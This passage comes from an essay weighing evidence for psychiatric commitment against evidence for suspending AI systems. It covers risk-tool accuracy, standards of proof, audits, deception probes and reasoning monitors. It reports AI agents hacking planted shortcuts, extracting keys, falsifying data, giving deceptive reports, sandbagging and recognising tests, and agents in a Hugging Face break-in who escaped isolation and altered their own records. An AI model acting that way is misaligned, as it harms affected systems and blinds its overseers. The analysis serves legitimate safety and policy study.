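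Most of the studies measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin flip would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. For violent reoffending, the four tools with enough good data had combined AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72, which is clearly better than guessing, but they often rank people in the wrong order.

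Klein had told the justices that such predictions are much better in the short term than over many years. Ogonah and colleagues found no difference in AUC between predictions covering up to a year, one to five years, and longer. But none of their categories isolates the next few days, where Klein's claim is most plausible.

A court needs to know how many of the people rated high-risk go on to be violent. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples covering 24,827 people. Typically, about 41 per cent of people rated high-risk went on to be violent, and more than 90 per cent of low-risk ratings were correct, according to a later paper, *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*. Among people rated at moderate or high risk, the figure was 52 per cent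 for any offence and 23 per cent for sexual offences, according to National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*.

The share ranged from 30 to 74 per cent in the nine studies in the 2023 review that reported it. Such figures depend heavily on the base rate, the proportion of the whole group who would become violent. Suppose a tool flags 70 per cent of those who will be violent and clears 70 per cent of those who will not, both within the ranges that Ogonah and colleagues report. The table applies this tool to three groups of 1,000 people.

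| Share of the group who become violent | Rated high-risk | Of those, later violent | Of those rated low-risk, not violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 316 | 28 (9%) | 98% |
| 24% | 396 | 168 (42%) | 88% |
| 50% | 500 | 350 (70%) | 70% |

The tool is equally good in all three rows. But when few people are violent, a tool that wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless people produces more false alarms than there are violent people. About 24 per cent of the people in the 2012 review offended over an average of roughly four years, so the middle row's result is close to the review's 41 per cent. In the 2023 review, discharged patients committed new violent offences at a rate of about 4 per cent a year, which matches the first row.

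The low rate of violence also makes the high accuracy of low-risk ratings less impressive. In a group where 4 per cent will be violent, someone who rated everybody low-risk would be right 96 per cent of the time.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct predictions. In 47 of the 50 studies, the researchers counted new offences, mostly from criminal records, and so missed unreported assaults. They could also follow only patients whom a hospital had released. If staff kept the most dangerous patients inside, the studies could not count correct predictions about them. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as being at high risk of bias, partly because only one had checked calibration, which is whether, for example, about 30 per cent of people given a 30 per cent risk go on to offend. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support using these tools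 as the only basis for detention or release.

### Patients on whom physicians disagree

Even if physicians predicted harm accurately, that would not show that commitment prevents it. Comparing committed patients with released ones doesn't show this either, since physicians commit the patients who worry them most. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) avoided this problem in *A Danger to Self and Others*, a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

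A physician in a Pennsylvania emergency department can hold someone for up to five days after judging that mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others. Patients generally see whichever physician is free next. A physician near the high end of the range of hospitalisation rates hospitalised 93 per cent of patients and one near the low end 64 per cent, so for some patients hospitalisation depended on which physician was free.

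Emanuel and colleagues used this as a natural experiment. They worked out how readily each physician hospitalised other patients, then compared people who had arrived at the same hospital in the same kind of shift. In an invented example, one physician hospitalises 90 of 100 similar patients and another hospitalises 70 of 100. If three more of the first physician's patients than of the second's are later charged with a violent crime, the 20 extra hospitalisations must account for the difference, so each one raises the chance of a charge by 15 percentage points. This assumes that the physician affects later events only through the decision to hospitalise, which is reasonable here because a different team treats the patient on the ward and decides whether to seek a longer stay.

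The data covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults between 2014 and 2023. About 43 per cent were judgment calls, in which some physicians would have hospitalised the patient and others would not. For this group, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of both harms it is meant to prevent. Over the next three months, it raised the chance of a violent crime charge from 3.3 to 5.9 per cent and the chance of death by suicide or overdose from 1.1 to 2.1 per cent.

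The starting figures matter as much as the increases. If all of these patients had gone home, at least 95 in 100 would have neither faced a violent charge nor died by suicide or overdose within three months. Some of those 95 might still have attempted suicide and survived, or hit someone who never told the police, so they were not all necessarily safe. But the figure does suggest that most patients were not about to do the worst things physicians fear.

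Emanuel and colleagues think disruption explains at least part of the harm. Patients' earnings fell by about 19 per cent in the following quarter, and more of them entered a homeless shelter for the first time. Hospitalisation did not make them more likely to use outpatient care afterwards. The loss of earnings seems to come from longer stays, but deaths also rose among patients held for five days or less. This casts doubt on the view, which the staged scheme for AI partly relied on, that a patient loses only a few days to a short emergency hold.

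#### What the study leaves open

The results don't cover patients whom every physician would hospitalise, such as someone found attempting suicide who still intends to die. Hospital may well save many of them. When Emanuel and colleagues simply compared everyone hospitalised with everyone released, they found no significant difference in either outcome. This could be because hospital harmed the borderline patients and helped the clear ones, but there are other possible explanations.

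Which patients count as borderline also depends on the place. Allegheny County's physicians hospitalised 78 per cent of the people they evaluated, so their borderline cases may be milder than those in a county that hospitalises half. Hospital might help the borderline patients in that second county. The results are also preliminary, and a criminal charge is an imperfect sign of violence.

*Addington* does not govern these holds. A physician can order one without a judge and without having to show clear and convincing evidence, and hospitals in the sample sought to hold fewer than 1 per cent of patients for as long as 180 days. The study is therefore strong evidence about short confinement on weak proof, but it bears only indirectly on indefinite confinement under the *Addington* standard.

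### Why wrongful confinement is harder to see

In March 2012 a man opened fire at Western Psychiatric Hospital in Pittsburgh, leaving two people dead and seven injured. He had been involuntarily hospitalised before, and medical staff had been considering another evaluation. Emanuel and colleagues have no doubt that the shooting influenced later decisions in borderline cases. Hospital administrators told them that physicians often feel pressure to hospitalise, sometimes from exhausted relatives or people afraid for their own safety. Elsewhere, similar attacks by people who were never hospitalised have led to calls for wider commitment laws.

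No later event reveals a wrongful confinement. If a harmless patient spends five days on a ward and then harms nobody, the record looks just like that of a dangerous patient whom the hospital treated successfully. Even the 2025 study, which detected the damage across thousands of cases, cannot identify one patient who should have gone home, because nobody can observe what that patient would have done. The physician who made the mistake will probably never learn of it. Burger expected staff and relatives to notice a wrongful commitment. They may notice that a patient is not ill, but they can hardly tell whether the patient would have been violent if released.

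When public safety is at stake, physicians hear much more about patients who were wrongly released than about patients who were wrongly committed. Their threshold for commitment is therefore likely to fall over time, and a demanding standard of proof is one of the few things that counteracts this. The imbalance is smaller when the danger is to the patient, since a former patient's overdose at home rarely makes the news, whether or not a hospital had held them.

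An authority that suspends AI systems would face the same bias, probably more strongly, because everyone would hear about a disaster, while a suspended AI cannot show that it would have been harmless. The authority could measure its mistakes with the Pittsburgh method, by assigning borderline cases at random to stricter and more lenient reviewers and tracking the systems that were left running. This would require many cases and tolerable harms, so it could work for ordinary systems but not for those that might cause a catastrophe.

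### What the evidence means for Addington

Burger was right that expert evidence seldom gives certainty, but he treated proving illness and proving danger as much the same problem. Clinicians who know a patient well can often agree that he is seriously ill, so a state could frequently prove illness by clear and convincing evidence, and sometimes beyond reasonable doubt. Future violence is harder to prove. If the state had to prove that this particular patient will attack someone, a rating that is right 41 per cent of the time would not meet even a preponderance standard.

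Where a statute requires only a likelihood of harm, as New Hampshire's did, a high-risk rating is stronger evidence, but the poor quality of the research makes the size of the risk uncertain. Clear and convincing evidence of a 40 per cent risk, for example, would require a tool that researchers had tested on similar patients and checked for calibration, and few tools have been. Good evidence about the individual, such as several recent assaults, can make up for this, largely because it places the patient in a group with a much higher base rate.

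The Pittsburgh results favour requiring more proof than physicians there now do. A stricter standard should release the borderline patients first, and releasing them would have been better on average for everyone concerned. The results also weaken Burger's argument that an ill person gains little from going free. But they don't show how far to raise the standard, because the estimates of how the effect of commitment changes from clearer to more doubtful cases are too imprecise. At some point a higher standard starts to release people whom hospital would have saved, and nobody knows whether that point lies above or below clear and convincing evidence.

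A standard of proof determines whom the state may confine, which is useful only if confinement reduces the danger. In Pittsburgh, confinement apparently increased the danger for many patients after their release. Better follow-up care, or help keeping a job and a home, might prevent more deaths than any change in the standard.

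## What tests and incidents can prove about an AI's alignment

Researchers can check predictions of violence by following patients after discharge. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI, because no tribunal has suspended some suspect systems and released others. It's also unknown how many systems now in use are dangerous. Researchers therefore test how well most of their methods find faults by using models in which they planted the faults themselves. The resulting figures can be precise, but it's unclear how far they apply to faults that nobody planted.

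Most of the evidence below concerns misalignment, which is the harder to prove of the tribunal's two findings.

### Behavioural tests

The simplest evidence comes from putting a model where it could misbehave and counting how often it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many such tests. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a shortcut in a nearby system that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. In another test, the models met a warning or an access error during office work. Sol tried to get around it in 64 per cent of runs, compared with 19 per cent for Astra.

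Testers can repeat these situations enough times to estimate rates very precisely. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on AI welfare, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt included an explanation of the harm false data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate in that situation is almost certainly below 0.015 per cent. A psychiatrist will never have such a precise figure for a patient. But the figure covers only one situation, and OpenAI warns that finding no attacks on its planted shortcut gives only limited evidence about other tasks.

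To cover more ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past sessions and had each model produce the next turn while another AI simulated the computer tools' responses. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4, with level 3 meaning conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

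OpenAI thinks such behaviour in coding generally comes from eagerness to finish the job and from reading instructions too permissively. If so, a level 3 flag is evidence of careless conduct and only weak evidence of dangerous goals. Level 4 covers conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan, which is closer to what a tribunal would want to know about. The monitor has only assigned level 4 in false alarms and artificial tests, so nobody knows how well it would recognise a real case.

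*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this difficulty by testing only whether an agent's report matched what it had done. It used 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment services, each with some pressure that might tempt an agent to mislead the user, and paired each with a version without the pressure. In one task the agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another sent a text file it had made under the original file name and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

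An AI judge counted a report as deceptive only if the execution record contradicted it, or if the agent evaded or left out a problem it had already seen. Courts handle this sort of evidence well because anyone can compare the report with the record. It establishes misleading conduct, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left intent aside. One weakness is that the judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested and among those with the higher rates of deception.

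### Audits for hidden goals

Behavioural tests look for a kind of misconduct the tester already has in mind, whereas in an audit the investigator has to find out what is wrong with a model without being told. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early audit on a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

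Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses. Using ordinary conversation, it found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised that to 58.0 per cent. On the hardest group of models to audit, the investigator's average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent.

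These figures overstate how well the method works, because an attempt counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. Even after a successful audit, a tribunal would receive a list of suspicions that were mostly wrong. Every model also had a hidden problem, so the study cannot show how often an investigator would accuse a model that had none. There is a hint that this would happen, because a tool that altered models' internal activity to make their answers more honest often led them to admit to misalignment they did not have. A tribunal should treat such an admission at least as warily as a confession that police obtained under pressure.

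*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models for another team to examine. Two were sandbagging, which means hiding abilities during a test, and three were innocent. The first team could also give any model harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the examiners had classified one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

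Burger worried in *Addington* that juries would commit people who were merely odd, and the professionals here made a very similar mistake. The result is close to a worst case because the first team was trying to mislead the examiners. Taylor and colleagues also say that ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate error rates.

A low test score does not prove that a model is harmless if the model can hide its abilities. Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the task restored its full performance every time. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so the method is much better at showing what a model can do than whether it was hiding its abilities.

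### Detectors that read internal activity

A probe is a small program that reads the numbers passing through a model's network and estimates, for instance, whether the model is lying. Probes could help most when the transcript looks innocent. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 example conversations, half of which contained a statement that the speaker had reason to know was false. They then compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though one of them did have it. With the written reasoning removed, the two models' transcripts could not be told apart. The best probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

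That result is impressive, and an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on the same problem. But Hollinsworth and colleagues are careful to say that their probes detect statements the model treats as false, not intent or statements that mislead while being true. An AI with dangerous goals would pass if nobody asked it the right question. The training examples were also mostly artificial.

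Other results show that probes easily fail outside the conditions in which researchers built them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 simple probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that frame a conversation, explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. It recommends choosing a probe to suit the kind of deception one expects, but a tribunal may not know that in advance.

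*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites probes that reached an AUC of between 0.96 and 0.999 on one kind of deception. On another kind, a study reported 0.374, which is worse than chance, so the probe tended to rate honest statements as more suspicious than lies. The paper suggests this could happen when researchers fit a probe only on conversations in which the model is expected to answer truthfully. The true answer and the expected answer are then always the same, so the probe may learn to recognise the expected answer. When a model is expected to lie, the two answers differ, and the probe may rate the lie as more honest than the truth. An expert who had checked the probe only on truthful conversations would have no warning of this.

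Zhang and colleagues also tried probes on their office tasks. They had an open model read the other agents' transcripts and probed that model's activity, so they did not examine the agents themselves. They had few real cases of agents leaving things out or being evasive, so they added dialogues invented by another AI to the training examples. They call the experiment preliminary, and a tribunal should give it little weight.

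### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A tribunal could use this reasoning much like a suspect's diary, because it can separate an honest mistake from a deliberate one when the actions look identical. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does badly on a safety evaluation, where its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back.

An AI's reasoning can also rule out an innocent explanation. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and in some runs Astra attacked targets outside its task. In a subset of runs especially likely to produce this behaviour, Astra always considered the limits of the task in its reasoning, so a lawyer could not easily argue that it had failed to notice them.

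A model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra, the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, better able to control what it writes there, and able to do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI concludes that the field needs auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues also point to numerous incidents in which training accidentally put pressure on the written reasoning, which may teach a model to write what its trainers like to read.

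An incriminating passage in a model's reasoning is still strong evidence, although the model may consider an idea and then reject it. A clean record of reasoning proves much less than it did a few years ago. If the AI's agent relied on one, the board should ask the developer whether training ever rewarded clean reasoning.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better because it suspects a test, as patients sometimes do because a psychiatrist is watching. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.5, an older model, did so in 27.7 per cent at the high setting. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

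OpenAI tried to estimate how much awareness of being tested affects its results. In its replay of employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, against 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is reasonable, but it removes only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

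The worst possibility is a model that behaves well mainly because it believes someone is watching. OpenAI has pointed out that such a model would behave well only when it believes this, and might misbehave whenever it wrongly thinks it is unobserved. More tests of the same kind would all give the same reassuring result.

Recognising a test can also make a harmless system look dangerous. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly judges that they are fake, the exercises provide much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute has not settled whether this is the case. It also notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated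 before they overstepped their limits. An AI's belief that it was being tested is therefore at best a partial defence, because a system that acts on that belief and is sometimes mistaken will do real damage.

### Seeing intentions in ambiguous behaviour

Evaluators may also mistake confused behavior for a plan. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s research on whether apes could master human language. In their view, the ape researchers too readily attributed human traits to animals, relied too much on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They fear that research on scheming is open to the same mistakes. Their criticism is about method and does not show that AI systems cannot scheme.

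The UK institute's tests of Astra show how a single transcript can mislead. Some transcripts show the model deceiving the maintainers of a simulated software project so that they would accept malicious code, and anyone who read one of these alone would probably call it a plot. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra conducted such attacks in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra therefore seems to have attacked mostly because it treated whatever nobody had forbidden as allowed. That is still dangerous, but a clearer instruction removes most of the danger, and a board that must use the least restrictive means could hardly order a suspension where an instruction would do. The two attacks that happened despite the clearer instruction are much more troubling than the other sixty.

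A tribunal should probably not decide on striking transcripts alone. It could require whoever presents one to say how often the behaviour occurs and what the same model does when the supposed motive is absent. Zhang and colleagues' paired tasks and the institute's varied instructions are both ways of finding out. It would also help if the authority had to say, before the tests, what result would count against its theory.

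### What the Hugging Face records established

Few AI incidents have left as detailed a record as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning.

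What the agents did is fairly clear. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. If a statute had made this an offence, a prosecutor could probably have proved it beyond reasonable doubt.

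Fortune and METR agree that agents broke into Hugging Face, but they differ on why the agents did it and whether they knew they were overstepping. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the evaluation, and said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". OpenAI had said that the models had no malicious intent. A month later METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the attack "seemed" to be mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. It also found that agents had joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

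Burger drew a similar contrast in *Addington* between proving an act and interpreting it. Addington did not dispute his threats and assaults, but the jury still had to decide whether he was dangerous.

The motive matters much more to a tribunal predicting what a system will do next than to one deciding whether it is misaligned. An agent that breaks into a company to earn a passing score is misaligned on either account, because its developers did not want it to pursue that goal. If the agents attacked because many of them had impossible tasks, as METR's account suggests, the same model might be safe on ordinary work, and a restriction might be enough. If they had learned to ignore limits whenever they got in the way, a restriction would not be enough.

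Engineers can test such explanations in a way that nobody can with a patient. OpenAI's planted shortcut, described above, was partly such a test. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and Sol, one of the models involved in July, attacked the shortcut in more than half the runs. That supports the view that hopeless tasks trigger the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other triggers.

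Even the record of events had gaps. METR says that its data missed a small fraction of the agents' communication, and that the long transcripts forced it to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Some agents had tampered with the record of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI could also redact the report before publication, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. A tribunal should prefer records that the AI could not have altered, such as those kept by the systems it attacked.

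The agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so a test of a single copy may understate what a group can do. In the AI's favor, about 500 agents used the message board without taking part in the attack, though some may have stopped running before it began. If the authority treated all copies of a model as one person, it would have to explain at a hearing why the 700 that did take part are better evidence of that person's character than the 500.

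METR has since argued for fuller inquiries into whether agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, and which training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR says this could take weeks or months. The illustrative thirty-day limit for an investigation on probable cause in the staged scheme above might therefore be too short for a complicated case.

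### How much a positive result proves

When a test flags an AI as dangerous, the strength of that evidence depends on the base rate of dangerous systems as well as on the test's accuracy, as with predictions of violence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one system in 100 is dangerous, and that the test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

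Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. So 80 of the 575 flagged systems are dangerous, or about 14 per cent. A flag is 16 times as likely for a dangerous system as for a harmless one, and each independent positive result multiplies the odds by that figure:

odds after the test = odds before × (0.80 / 0.05)

The odds start at 1 to 99. One positive result makes them 16 to 99, or 14 per cent, and a second makes them 256 to 99, or 72 per cent. By the rough numbers used earlier, 72 per cent passes the preponderance standard but falls just short of clear and convincing evidence.

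The second step works only if the two results are independent, meaning that a harmless system that failed once is no more likely than any other harmless system to fail again. If half of the 495 false alarms instead come from a harmless habit that sets off the test every time, a second run will flag those roughly 248 systems again, along with about 6 of the other false alarms and 64 of the dangerous systems.

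| Result | Dangerous systems flagged | Harmless systems flagged | Chance that a flagged system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Two positives, fully independent | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Two positives, half of the false alarms lasting | 64 | 254 | 20% |

Repeated tests of one model usually look more like the last row, because the same weights produce the same habits each time, and a model that recognises one test will probably recognise a similar one. Changing the method does not always help. In the UK institute's auditing game, harmless oddities misled the examiners who read transcripts and also caused false alarms in the probes that read internal activity. By running a test 10,000 times on one model, a tribunal can learn almost exactly how often the model does something, but very little about whether that behaviour is a sign of danger.

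Pieces of evidence are more independent when they would be wrong for different reasons. A log of a real break-in and an outside audit are unlikely to share a flaw, but two probes trained on the same conversations probably do. The authority should therefore have to explain what could have made each piece of evidence wrong and whether the same cause could have affected the others. Developers run most of these tests on their own models, which is another shared source of error.

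The starting figure matters just as much, and nobody knows it for AI. If one system in ten were dangerous, a single positive result would mean a 64 per cent chance of danger. If one in 1,000 were, the same result would mean less than 2 per cent. Even with the probe that caught 94 per cent of lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest denials, only 24 per cent of flagged denials would be lies if one denial in 100 were a lie. A tribunal may fairly start with a higher figure for a system that has already done something alarming, but it must not then count the same incident again as new evidence.

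Negative results work in the same way. Of the 9,425 systems that the invented test clears, 20 are dangerous, so passing lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If half of the dangerous systems that the test would have caught recognise that they are being tested and behave well, the test misses 60 dangerous systems, and passing lowers the chance only to about 0.6 per cent.

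A single alarm that puts the probability of misalignment at 14 per cent could still justify a brief pause, because that is far above the 1 per cent threshold that applies if a wrongful release is 99 times as bad as a wrongful suspension. The alarm could not support a long suspension under any of the three American standards of proof, so the authority would have to use the pause to find evidence of a different kind.

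### Comparison with psychiatric evidence

Engineers can copy, rerun and inspect an AI, so in some ways it can be examined much better than a patient can. They can change a single instruction and see what difference it makes. Two psychiatrists who disagree about a patient can only interview him again, and he will have changed in the meantime.

Researchers have followed tens of thousands of people after psychiatric risk assessments and found that a high-risk rating is right roughly 41 per cent of the time. No comparable record exists for AI systems, and one would be hard to build because the systems change so fast. Sol and Astra came from the same company within months of each other, yet on the planted shortcut one cheated in more than half the runs and the other in none. Figures for one generation may therefore be a poor guide to the next. A developer cannot supply the missing record by running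 a million copies of one model, because for this purpose the copies count as a single case.

Giving an AI rights would also restrict how the authority could examine it. Copying a rights-bearing AI 10,000 times for a test would arguably create 10,000 persons. Permanently switching off the copies afterwards would amount to deleting them, which would violate the right to continuity of existence that Alexander and Simon propose. Retraining a copy to bring out hidden abilities raises the same problem. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the authority may do any of this without consent, or may only inspect the stored weights and replay old records. The AI's agent might well consent, because a harmless system would benefit most from tests that can distinguish it from a dangerous one.

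## Whether the wording of the standard changes decisions

The argument for clear and convincing evidence assumes that tribunals will suspend fewer AIs if they require it than if they require only a preponderance. Chief Justice Burger was not sure of this even for human patients. Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Addington*, he conceded that analysing what jurors understand by the three standards might be "largely an academic exercise", and that nobody might ever learn how the standards affect decisions. By then, a few researchers had studied the lowest and highest standards on a small scale, but not clear and convincing evidence, the middle one. Since then, researchers have asked judges what probability they attach to each standard and given mock jurors the same case with different instructions.

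### The probabilities that judges have in mind

*Legal Standards by the Numbers* (Seltzer, Canan and colleagues, 2016) describes a survey that asked 124 judges to translate six legal standards into percentages. Almost all of them sat on state trial courts, and they were surveyed at training conferences between December 2007 and April 2012. Nearly everyone replied, but they were not a random sample of American judges.

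Respondents to the most recent survey took clear and convincing evidence to mean a probability of 73.4 per cent on average. *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Schwartz and Seaman, 2013) reports that C.M.A. McCauliff's survey of federal judges in the early 1980s found an average of 75.0 per cent. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) surveyed jurors as well as judges but did not ask about clear and convincing evidence. The table gives the average answers in per cent and, for the most recent survey, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers varied.

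| Standard | Simon and Mahan, judges | Simon and Mahan, jurors | McCauliff, judges | Seltzer and colleagues, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | – | – | 45.5 | 49.7 (16.6) |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 61 | 77 | 55–56 | 54.4 (5.4) |
| Clear and convincing evidence | – | – | 75.0 | 73.4 (10.6) |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | 89 | 79 | 90.3 | 90.1 (7.0) |

The rough figure of 75 per cent for the middle standard therefore has some support, and 95 per cent for the criminal standard is a little stricter than most judges would make it. But individual judges' answers varied a lot. In McCauliff's survey, 111 of 170 judges put clear and convincing evidence between 70 and 80 per cent, 31 put it at 65 per cent or lower, and 28 put it at 85 per cent or higher.

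If a board of such judges agreed that an AI was 67 per cent likely to be dangerous, nearly one in five would find the standard met. At 82 per cent, about one in six would still refuse to suspend it. Members could therefore disagree about a suspension even when they agree on how likely the AI is to be dangerous.

Judges disagreed even more about probable cause, and their average for it was close to their average for preponderance, although probable cause is meant to be the lower standard. This is a problem for a staged scheme that allows a thirty-day investigation of an AI on probable cause, because some reviewers would demand about as much proof as for a civil verdict and others far less.

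### What jurors understand

Simon and Mahan's jurors were 69 people on jury duty in Champaign County, Illinois. They listened to a recorded homicide trial, deliberated in groups of six, and then answered many of the questions that the judges had answered by post. On average, they put preponderance of the evidence at a probability of 77 per cent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 79 per cent, which leaves almost no room for clear and convincing evidence in between. Eleven of the 69 would have convicted someone whose probability of guilt was 50 per cent or less.

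These jurors answered the question about civil cases just after sitting through a murder trial, which may have pushed their answers up. But 88 sociology students, who gave much the same answers as judges about the criminal standard, also put preponderance at about 76 per cent. Schwartz and Seaman cite a later survey of former jurors in Wyoming, in which 38 per cent of the 68 who had heard civil cases wrongly believed that they had to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt.

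If jurors demand that much in an ordinary civil case, raising the official standard to clear and convincing evidence might change little. Burger suspected that people understand the middle standard least well, but the surveys suggest that many jurors misunderstand the lowest one too. People may answer a questionnaire differently from how they would decide a real case, and experiments come closer to testing their decisions.

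### Experiments with mock jurors

In the early 1970s the Jury Project at the London School of Economics played a recorded rape trial to panels of mock jurors and changed only the instruction about proof. Conviction rates were highest when jurors were told that guilt need only be more likely than not. They were slightly lower when the instruction required proof beyond reasonable doubt, defined as a doubt "for which reasons can be given", and much lower when it told jurors to feel "sure and certain" of guilt. The gap between the two criminal instructions was therefore larger than the gap between the "reasonable doubt" instruction and the civil standard.

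Dorothy Kagehiro and W. Clark Stanton published experiments on all three standards in 1985. Psychology students read a summary of the evidence in a civil trial. Some then received a conventional legal definition of one standard, and others a definition with a number, such as 51, 71 or 91 per cent. In both experiments plaintiffs won less often as the standard rose, but the difference was statistically significant only when the definition included a number.

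A later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reached the same conclusion about such studies and reported that combining a number with the legal definition also worked. It suggests that numbers help because a percentage has a place on a scale from 0 to 100, which jurors lack when they hear only "convincing". But Kagehiro and Stanton had only about 200 students in each experiment, divided among several instructions, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of the words alone.

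Schwartz and Seaman tested for that effect with 500 American adults recruited online in November 2011. Participants read about a dispute over a golf ball patent and decided whether it was invalid because the invention was obvious. In the real case, two juries had reached opposite conclusions. Everyone read the same facts and arguments, but the instruction about proof varied. Of those told that the challenger had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, 27.1 per cent found the patent invalid, compared with 38.3 per cent of those told that a preponderance was enough. If the instruction made no difference, a gap that large would arise only about 3 per cent of the time.

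The wording of the standard can change decisions, at least when someone explains it. Participants were told that clear and convincing evidence makes something "highly probable" and that this standard falls between preponderance and the criminal standard. The effect was moderate. Most participants upheld the patent under either standard, so a real jury that began with those views might have reached the same verdict under both. The participants also decided alone, after about seventeen minutes online, and an earlier pilot with 150 law students had found no effect.

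A third group received the clear and convincing instruction with an extra sentence saying that the burden was easier to meet because the patent examiner had never seen a key piece of evidence. In this group 43.6 per cent found the patent invalid, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result under preponderance. The size of the extra sentence's effect is uncertain, because when Schwartz and Seaman repeated the same instruction with a new group four months later, only 32.8 per cent found the patent invalid. They warn against comparing the two rounds directly, but the drop is nearly as large as the gap between the two standards in the first round.

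Anyone drafting a law on AI suspension should therefore read the sentences around the standard carefully. A statute might require clear and convincing evidence but add that the government's burden is easier to meet if the AI has hidden its reasoning. That addition could lower the standard for every system with an unclear record, even though it seems minor and sensible.

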